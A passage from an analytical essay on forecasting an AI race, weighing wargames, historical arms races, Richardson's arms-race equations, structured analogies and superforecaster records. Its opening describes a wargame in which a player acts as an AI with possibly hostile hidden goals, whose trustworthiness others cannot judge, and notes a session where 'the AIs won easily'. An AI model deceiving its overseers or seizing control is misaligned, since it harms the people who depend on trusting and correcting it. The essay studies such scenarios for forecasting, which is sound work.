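The exercise has roles for governments, companies, the safety community and the AI itself. The person playing the AI draws its goals at random, and these may be compatible with human interests, opposed to them or a mixture of both. Because a person plays the AI, the other players can negotiate with it without knowing whether they can trust it. No one plays the AI in RAND's exercises or in Intelligence Rising.

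One player described two sessions that began with different assumptions about national leaders. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expected it to be in reality, and it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country while everybody else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed the difference to China having much less leverage than the United States.

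The two sessions show how much the ending can depend on what the organisers tell players about a single government. They are too few to establish that American caution matters more than Chinese caution, especially since the first scenario was built around a pause. A forecaster who uses such a game has to judge from other evidence how likely its starting assumptions are.

### Results that the design may have produced

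Governments struggled to keep up with AI companies in Intelligence Rising and in RAND's European exercises. In RAND's American exercises, players doubted that the government could judge what AI systems were able to do. Together, these results are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because RAND's American and European exercises share a method and all the designers chose situations in which governments were short of information.

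RAND found that players in the Robot Insurgency sessions badly wanted to know who was behind the attack, information the briefing had withheld. Similarly, the European officials wanted independent experts because their scenario gave them no trustworthy way to evaluate the model. These results are useful for deciding what to prepare, but they provide little evidence of how often governments will actually lack such information.

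Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the features of the game connected with each pattern. Here are some of these connections, including a few that follow from the rules.

| What happened in Intelligence Rising | Part of the design that may encourage it |
|---|---|
| Companies raced | Progress in research opens the way to more powerful systems, and each team has its own conditions for victory |
| Teams stole research | Every team has cyber power, and the technology tree includes cyber weapons |
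| Blocs formed along national lines | Each government typically has one company from its own country in the game |
| Governments reacted late | Each team gets two policy actions per two-year turn |
| Parties broke agreements | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it wants to comply or cheat |

A rule can encourage behaviour that would also occur in real life. Spies do steal technology, so leaving cyber power out of the game would have been a worse mistake. But it is hard to tell how much the players' choices add to what the rules already imply.

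The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The US team had two policy actions per turn, which gave it only four in a presidential term, and it sometimes used them to win the next election. A real administration can do far more in four years. Still, government players could have used their actions on future dangers and mostly chose not to, so the rules don't entirely explain the finding.

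The broken agreements may also make the players look less trustworthy than they were. If four parties sign a treaty and each has a 20% chance of cheating, independently of the others, at least one will cheat 59% of the time. "Usually at least one defection" is therefore consistent with each signatory complying 80% of the time. Someone forecasting whether China would honour a treaty with the United States needs the defection rate for each party, which the facilitators didn't report.

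Another rule makes races with several winners look especially dangerous. Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately for safety, and a single failure makes the game end badly. If each roll has an 80% chance of success, the chance that every system is safe is 80% for one team, 64% for two and 51% for three. But if the companies all used similar safety methods, their systems might succeed or fail together, and the number of teams would matter much less.

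The session also has to end after a few hours. On the last turn, a team that waits may never get another chance to deploy its system, and one that cheats won't face retaliation. Game theorists would expect players to break promises under those conditions, even if they had cooperated until then. Real leaders might behave similarly if they all believed AGI was days away, but their race would have no scheduled end.

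### Who was in the room

In at least 10 games of Intelligence Rising, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. But only four games were for groups from AI companies, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are very concerned about AI risk.

This may explain why somebody championed AI safety in almost every game. It also makes the companies' behaviour more striking, because players with these views deployed systems despite the danger. If the choice of players had been the main influence, the companies would probably have delayed more often. The rules and the pressure of competition are likelier explanations, though the games can't separate their effects.

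The portrayal of China is harder to trust. Of the 43 games, 21 were in the UK, 7 were in the US, and 8 were fully remote. None of the in-person games was in China. The facilitators noticed that many players, who were mostly American or European, felt more comfortable playing Western leaders. Yet China repeatedly behaved more responsibly and predictably than the United States in the games. That could reflect a real difference between the two governments or a belief common among people who attend such games. Swaine's simulation suggests that a Chinese team may see something its American counterparts don't expect.

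Players also had trouble switching from a Democratic US president to a Republican one. The facilitators reported that such transitions usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. They also found that portrayals of Republican presidents varied a lot, so this pattern probably depends heavily on who played the president.

The list of teams leaves out some of the most important companies. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI, assuming that the partnership would last. They acknowledge that the game doesn't capture the importance of start-ups or individuals such as Sam Altman. The players representing Alphabet and Microsoft couldn't have shown whether Anthropic's leaders would delay their next model.

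### The designers' reply

The designers admit most of these weaknesses and have reasonable answers to some. For example, they limited the number of teams after trying others in early, free-form games, where teams without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome.

The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected, partly to make players less confident that AGI was far away. By 2024 the faster pace had proved surprisingly accurate. This supports the technology tree as a forecast of AI capabilities, but it isn't evidence that the players' decisions were realistic.

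A better argument is that the games changed the facilitators' minds. After years of running them, all three were significantly more worried that a race could lead to war, because they had repeatedly seen the side in second place attack. If the game merely reproduced its designers' initial beliefs, the results shouldn't have surprised them. But watching the same vivid ending many times can make it feel more likely, even if the game is unrealistic.

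Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop their own exercises and compare the results. Similar findings from games with different rules, run in different countries, would be much better evidence than another 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

Organisers could also test a rule directly by running two versions of a game. Suppose governments react too late in 80% of games when they have two actions per turn, and in 50% when they have six. The organisers would need about 40 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of about 80 is nearly twice as many games as the three facilitators ran in four years.

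Two-hour exercises make this more practical. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of completed simulations, enough for several such comparisons if the organisers had planned them that way. For example, organisers could randomly assign groups to two versions of the Two Moonshots briefing, one with China's programme on schedule and the other with it two years behind. If players recommended racing equally often in both, their advice would depend less on China's progress than they might claim.

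## The case for historical analogy: earlier arms and technology races

History is the only source of decisions that people made with stakes anything like those of an AI race. Leaders in past arms races spent real money and risked war, while players in a wargame know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Historians can often read both sides' papers and compare what each government expected with what its rival did.

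### Battleships, 1898–1914

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, didn't expect it to match the Royal Navy, but he predicted that Britain would make concessions rather than fight a fleet strong enough to cripple its own. He also doubted that Britain could come to terms with its colonial rivals, France and Russia. Britain settled its disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete.

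In 1909, Britain overestimated how quickly Germany would build dreadnoughts. Ministers suspected Germany of secretly speeding up construction and warned that it might have 17 by spring 1912. The Admiralty wanted six new ships, and ministers who hoped to save money offered four. After a public outcry, Britain ordered eight. In spring 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers. Winston Churchill, who had argued for four, later wrote that the secret German ships had never existed.

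In 1912 Churchill, who was in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year. Germany turned down this "naval holiday", but it soon began spending more on its army, and the naval race had slowed by 1914. A forecaster who looked only at shipbuilding would have expected relations to improve, but a crisis in the Balkans led to war that summer.

### Atomic and hydrogen bombs

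Many of the scientists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl point out that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans were racing a competitor that had dropped out, although Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push ahead given what they knew.

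In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers showing that Germany had no bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. A forecaster who knew that the project had started out of fear of a German bomb, and that Germany had none, would have wrongly predicted that it would stop. By then it had a huge staff and budget, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

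American officials then underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one that August, helped by spies in the American project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord concludes from this spying that an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas, so its rivals would stay close behind.

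The Soviet test led to an argument in Washington over the hydrogen bomb. The government's scientific advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, since a test would be hard to hide. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

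Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued its work. This is one man's judgement, written decades later, but he was on the side whose reaction Fermi and Rabi were trying to predict. Soviet work had also begun before Truman's decision.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA predicted late that year that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force predicted 500. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that would leave their country open to attack.

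The most important forecast was the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the heads of the intelligence agencies approved in early 1960. They had no count of Soviet missiles, so they reasoned from what Soviet planners would want:

1. They calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites.
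2. They judged that building so many would take a crash programme, and that even this force couldn't prevent American retaliation.
3. They saw no sign of a crash programme, so they concluded that the Soviets were aiming for a smaller force, big enough to deter an attack or strike first if war seemed imminent.
4. They put that force at 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

The Air Force disagreed about later years because it thought Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority. The table compares both forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established, as given in Bird and Bird's CIA history, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

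| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200, which was 35 to 50 times the actual number of four. The agencies had argued about which end of that range was more likely, and none of them had suggested a number close to the actual one.

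Analysts saw the Soviets continue to test their first ICBM and took the tests as preparation for wide deployment. Their reasoning was sensible, but they didn't know that the Soviets had decided to deploy very few of these missiles because they were unwieldy and needed enormous launch facilities, and better models were on the way. A forecaster who sees an AI company testing a powerful model could make the same mistake by assuming that the company plans to release it widely.

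Some of the evidence correctly suggested that the Soviet Union had deployed few missiles. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range, rated none of the others probable and called four possible. CIA analysts estimated that a large deployment might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of them. The Air Force replied that spy planes hadn't yet covered most of the country.

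Each armed service also had money at stake. In a later 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which would receive most of the new American missiles, predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50. British analysts made more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same raw intelligence, because they started from different assumptions.

Soviet leaders encouraged Americans to overestimate Soviet missile strength. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel spying for the West exposed the bluff in 1961. By then the United States had about ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union.

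The false alarm over a missile gap affected American weapons policy. Bird and Bird report that after Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary privately told reporters that there was no gap, but the administration still sped up its missile programmes. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The Soviets then expanded their own force, which overtook the American one around the end of the decade.

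The large Soviet missile force did appear, several years later than forecast, and the American build-up was probably one of the reasons. Khrushchev's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis also gave his successors a motive to build it. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the forecasts contributed to the panic over the gap, but that Soviet successes in rocketry and space flight caused it.

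### Germ weapons after the 1972 ban

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons had little military value. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them worldwide but did not provide for routine inspections. American officials saw little reason for anyone to cheat, because they didn't think the weapons were worth having.

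The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it used an ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Scientists who later defected said they had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

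Each side had misread the other. A forecaster who predicted that the Soviet Union would sign and comply would have seemed right for years. Someone forecasting an AI treaty should therefore ask separately whether a country will sign, whether it will comply, and whether anyone could tell if it didn't.

### Forecasts that start races

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that merely describing AI development as a race could, like an actual race, encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

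The earlier stag hunt between two countries shows how talk could have this effect. When the loss from catastrophe was 40, each country did best to hold back if it thought its rival was at least 60% likely to do so. Suppose each government thinks the other is 65% likely to hold back, and then an influential forecast that the race is unstoppable lowers both estimates to 55%. Both then accelerate, although they would have held back without the forecast.

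AI may be especially prone to this. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake advances in AI and that others might then spend heavily trying to match them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that if the United States lowers its safety standards to stay ahead of China, unreliable AI in its infrastructure and armed forces could leave it weaker.

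Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated rivals, so they shouldn't always play down a rival's progress. The CIA expected the Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, and a rule of always halving the alarming estimate would have failed in 1949.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began looking for a mathematical description of how wars start. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for two countries with arms levels x and y:

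dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the countries add arms. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Before 1914, for example, Britain reacted to its rivals through a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. The fatigue terms, a and b, measure how much the cost of a country's existing arms restrains it from adding more. The terms g and h represent grievances that lead a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

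Arms levels settle if ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and g and h are both 10. If k and l are 0.3, each country ends up with 50 units of arms. If they are 0.45, each ends up with 200. Above 0.5, the race never settles, and both countries arm faster and faster. A forecaster who slightly underestimates how strongly governments react could therefore be badly wrong about where the race will end.

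In Richardson's model, two countries that start with enough weapons can race even if neither has a grievance, as long as their reactions to each other outweigh their fatigue. Richardson thought much of what people call aggression is really defensiveness.

Adding a competitor can also make a stable race unstable. With fatigue at 0.5 and reactions at 0.3, a race between two companies stabilizes. If a third company joins and each reacts to both rivals, each company's total reaction is 0.6, which exceeds its fatigue, and the race escalates without limit. An analyst who studied only OpenAI and Anthropic could miss this effect.

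Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances reacted in the same way, so the yearly increase in their combined budget should rise linearly with the budget. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives his data and a best-fitting line with a slope of 0.73, on which the increase is zero when the combined budget is £195 million. The last column of this table is calculated from that line.

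| Years | Average combined budget (£ million) | Actual increase (£ million) | Increase on the line (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The fit is remarkable, but it rests on four points, and Richardson drew the line after seeing them. The equation assumes the alliances are identical, so it doesn't show that more than half of the last increase came from Germany alone. It also implies that spending would have fallen if the combined budget in 1909 had been under £195 million instead of the actual £199 million, which is hard to believe given how small the difference is.

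Smith adds that accelerating budgets don't prove that two countries are reacting to each other. Spending could also accelerate if each country's generals and arms manufacturers kept winning bigger budgets at home, or if both countries feared a third.

Later tests were mostly disappointing. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as having arms races, and found that in most pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's. Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations like Richardson's is limited. India and Pakistan fitted such equations better than most pairs from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons.

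Anyone applying Richardson's equations to AI would have to choose what x and y measure, such as computing power or research spending, and could keep trying measures until one fitted. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for examining how strongly each side is reacting than for predicting next year's figures.

### How often arms races end in war

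In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%). These figures suggested that such a dispute during an arms race would very likely lead to war.

Critics objected to how Wallace measured arms races and chose disputes. For example, he split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so one war could count several times. Diehl (1983) recoded the data and found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, compared with about one in eight of the others. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

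In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The link is probably real, but much weaker than Wallace reported.

These studies start with countries that are already in a dispute, so they leave out arms races that never led to one. Douglas Gibler and colleagues (2005) instead started with rival countries and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Even so, only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 followed an arms race, so a slowdown in AI would remove only one possible cause of war between the United States and China.

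None of these studies can easily show whether arms races cause wars, because governments that expect a war also buy weapons. Many of the cases also predate nuclear weapons, which may make leaders more cautious. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that an AI race could speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. For a serious US–Chinese dispute, Diehl's 25% is a more reasonable starting point than Wallace's 82%, but there are good reasons to adjust it in either direction.

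### Structured analogies

People usually pick one past case that comes to mind and argue from it. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined procedure. Experts list similar past cases, rate them, and match each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the current situation. An administrator then turns their answers into a forecast.

In forecasts of eight conflicts, experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time and unaided experts 32%, about the same as in Green's thesis. When experts using the method could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of their forecasts were right, close to the role-players' 62%. Working with others didn't make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

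The 60% figure may partly reflect which experts met those conditions. People who can recall several cases from their own careers may be better forecasters anyway, or may have faced easier conflicts. The figure therefore doesn't show that giving an inexperienced analyst two analogies would have the same effect.

Experts were not more accurate when they were more confident. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that 28% of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of 35 low-confidence ones.

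To see how the procedure might work for AI, suppose Washington formally offers Beijing a joint limit on the largest training runs. Within a year, will Beijing accept a limit that the Americans can check, accept one they can't, or refuse? One expert might give these answers, with similarity ratings from 0 to 10 that are invented for this example.

| Past proposal | Similarity | What the other side did | Matching outcome |
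|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill's naval holiday, 1912 | 7 | Germany refused | Refuses |
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946 | 6 | The Soviet Union refused | Refuses |
| SALT I limits on missiles, 1972 | 5 | The Soviet Union agreed, and each side checked by satellite | Accepts, can be checked |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 4 | The Soviet Union signed and cheated | Accepts, can't be checked |

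The ratings add up to 22, of which refusals account for 13. If the administrator treats each outcome's share as its probability, there is a 59% chance that Beijing refuses, a 23% chance that it accepts a limit the Americans can check and an 18% chance that it accepts one they can't. A forecast based only on the most similar case would also be a refusal. Fermi and Rabi's pledge isn't in the table because the United States never proposed it.

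The ratings matter a great deal. Hatz describes a RAND study in which Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan because they thought it would lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. An expert who thinks China has nearly caught up in AI might therefore give SALT I an 8. The most similar case would then be one of acceptance, but refusal would still have the larger share, at 52% to 32%.

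Forgetting a case matters as much. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed limits on battleships, and Britain and Japan accepted them. If the first expert added that case with a similarity of 6, the chance of a limit the Americans can check would rise from 23% to 39%. This is a good reason to ask several experts to work separately and list as many cases as they can, as in *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004). Some of the experts should be former arms control negotiators, since hardly anyone else has direct experience of a similar decision.

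### How leaders choose their analogies

Leaders rarely work through a table like this. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied America's 1965 decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials compared the situation to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, the Korean War and France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

Khong found that the Korean War had the most influence. Officials inferred from it that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that China would intervene if they went too far. This helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over both harsher and milder options. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and faced a conventional invasion, while South Vietnam had neither a stable government nor a clear front line. He thought France's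 defeat in Vietnam was the better comparison, but his colleagues dismissed it.

According to Khong, officials tend to choose analogies for their surface similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence. Structured analogies should reduce the first problem, because experts have to consider several cases and rate them, but the procedure can't ensure that leaders will read the result.

Khong's evidence also suggests that an analyst who knows which historical analogy a leader believes in may be able to predict that leader's choice, even if the analogy is a bad one. For example, if Chinese leaders see an American offer as another Baruch Plan, they will probably refuse it.

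### Is AI too different from a weapon?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, objects that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. By a common definition, military budgets in an arms race grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4% to 5%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development in 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget. Private investment has since grown enormously, but most of it doesn't pay for weapons, so Scharre's point still applies.

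In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained lasting power from general-purpose technologies mainly by spreading them through their economies, and that being first to invent them mattered less. If governments agree with him, they have less reason to rush to build AGI than the United States had with the atomic bomb.

Private companies lead AI development, while governments ran the nuclear programmes. AI is also much harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Some researchers compare chips to uranium because they are physical objects from a few suppliers, but chips don't emit radiation that inspectors could detect. A thief can copy a trained model, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent.

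Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Nuclear history gives analysts concepts such as deterrence, which some have adapted to propose that states will deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. These are good reasons for policymakers to study nuclear history, but they don't make it a reliable basis for prediction. An analyst can infer what China will do from what the Soviet Union did only if the two situations are similar in the ways that affected the Soviet decision.

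Forecasters can better answer the objection by comparing decisions instead of technologies. A government deciding whether to trust a rival's offer of inspections faces much the same problem if the inspectors are looking for missiles or chips. Scharre himself thinks that AI creates a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Battleships and ICBMs created one too, so the objection is weakest for governments' decisions about their rivals.

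The objection is much stronger for decisions by companies. None of the four races shows how a chief executive weighs a pause against investors' demands, so an analyst needs other cases. Scharre gives one involving the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. To forecast whether an AI company will cut its safety tests short, an analyst should look for cases like this one, where the pressure came from a budget and a deadline rather than a foreign rival.

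## The case for scored forecasters and prediction markets

An AI company's pause has few close precedents. Supporters of scored forecasting think that in such cases an analyst should put precise questions to many people, score their answers, and rely on those who have been right before, instead of just asking an expert.

### Experts without a scoreboard

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from students on the eight conflicts that Green also used to test role-play. The experts were right 32% of the time and the students 29%, compared with 28% for guessing. Green and Armstrong's survey respondents had expected the experts to be right 45% of the time.

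Experts with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts were right 29% of the time, and newer ones 36%. INFORMS reported that confident experts also did worse than hesitant ones. Both gaps could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that experienced or confident experts are worse forecasters. But anyone choosing an adviser on the AI race would learn little about the adviser's accuracy from their experience or confidence.

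Green and Armstrong argue that people rarely improve at forecasting how rivals will act because they seldom get clear feedback. A conflict may drag on until the expert has changed jobs, or an adversary may leak false information.

Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts scored their forecasts over one to five years. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and to beat base rates on questions such as whether a leader would fall or a policy would change. Some reviewers concluded that experts do no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study never showed this.

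Tetlock and colleagues also scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The nuclear result is encouraging for forecasting AI development, because it concerns governments deciding whether to build a strategic technology. However, the samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give them a reasonable chance of being right.

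### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winner, the Good Judgment Project. In the first two years, its participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could update their answers as often as they liked.

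The researchers randomly assigned people in the tournament to groups. Some took 45 minutes of training that taught them to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others shared news and criticised each other's reasoning in online teams. After the first year, the researchers took 60 forecasters from the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

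Mellers and colleagues used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table shows half of each second-year score they reported. This matches the version explained earlier, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
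| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In a question's first week, untrained people working alone did barely better than if they had answered 50% every time. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last.

Participants chose which questions to answer, so some groups may have had easier ones, but teams and superforecasters stayed ahead when the researchers adjusted for this. Luck doesn't explain the superforecasters' lead either. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average in the second year. Part of their lead may still have come from having excellent teammates.

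Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked at more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. The best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and updating, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

### Combining forecasts

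The project also improved on the simple average of the crowd's forecasts by adjusting how it combined them, as *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains. The best method depends on why people disagree. An average cancels much of the error when people have all read the same news and each makes random errors, but it wastes information when each knows something the others don't.

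Suppose companies pause in 10% of comparable quarters. One forecaster hears that a company has cancelled a large order for computing time, and raises the estimate to 30%. Another hears only that the company's safety team has asked the board for a delay, and also says 30%. If the two clues are independent, each multiplies the odds of a pause by almost four, so the correct combined estimate is about 62%, whereas the average of the two forecasts is 30%. Tetlock and colleagues describe a method that tries to combine such clues correctly by measuring how far each person has moved from the base rate.

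Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a simpler method. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median forecast, giving more weight to recent forecasts in the figure it shows the public.

### Superforecasters and Green's experts

These results may not contradict Green's, because the tasks were different. Green's participants read a disguised description of a conflict, had no news to follow and made one forecast. People forecasting Berlusconi's fall could read the Italian papers and revise their answers for weeks. Green also asked which of several decisions the parties had made, often with no obvious default, while many tournament questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and "no change" is a good initial forecast for those.

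Training also involves more than rewording the question. Green and Armstrong asked some students how often each decision would occur in 100 similar situations. Those students were right 33% of the time, the same as students who picked the most likely decision. Imagining similar cases seems to help little unless people look up real ones.

The question of whether OpenAI will pause within 90 days resembles a tournament question, because it has a named company, daily news and a deadline. Predicting how Beijing would respond to an offer that Washington hasn't yet made is closer to predicting Green's conflicts, where role-players did far better than experts. Superforecasters might have a much smaller advantage on questions like this. Researchers could test this by giving superforecasters Green's disguised conflicts.

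### The record on AI

Superforecasters' skill at geopolitics hasn't carried over to AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and the experts gave 24.6%. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

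Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

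Forecasters underestimated revenue too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected scores of around 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test. The best systems ended 2025 at about 80%.

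AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points. Metaculus scores forecasts using the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If one side gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 50%, a 20-point lead is equivalent to the other side giving it 61%, and a 0.26-point lead to giving it 50.13%. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

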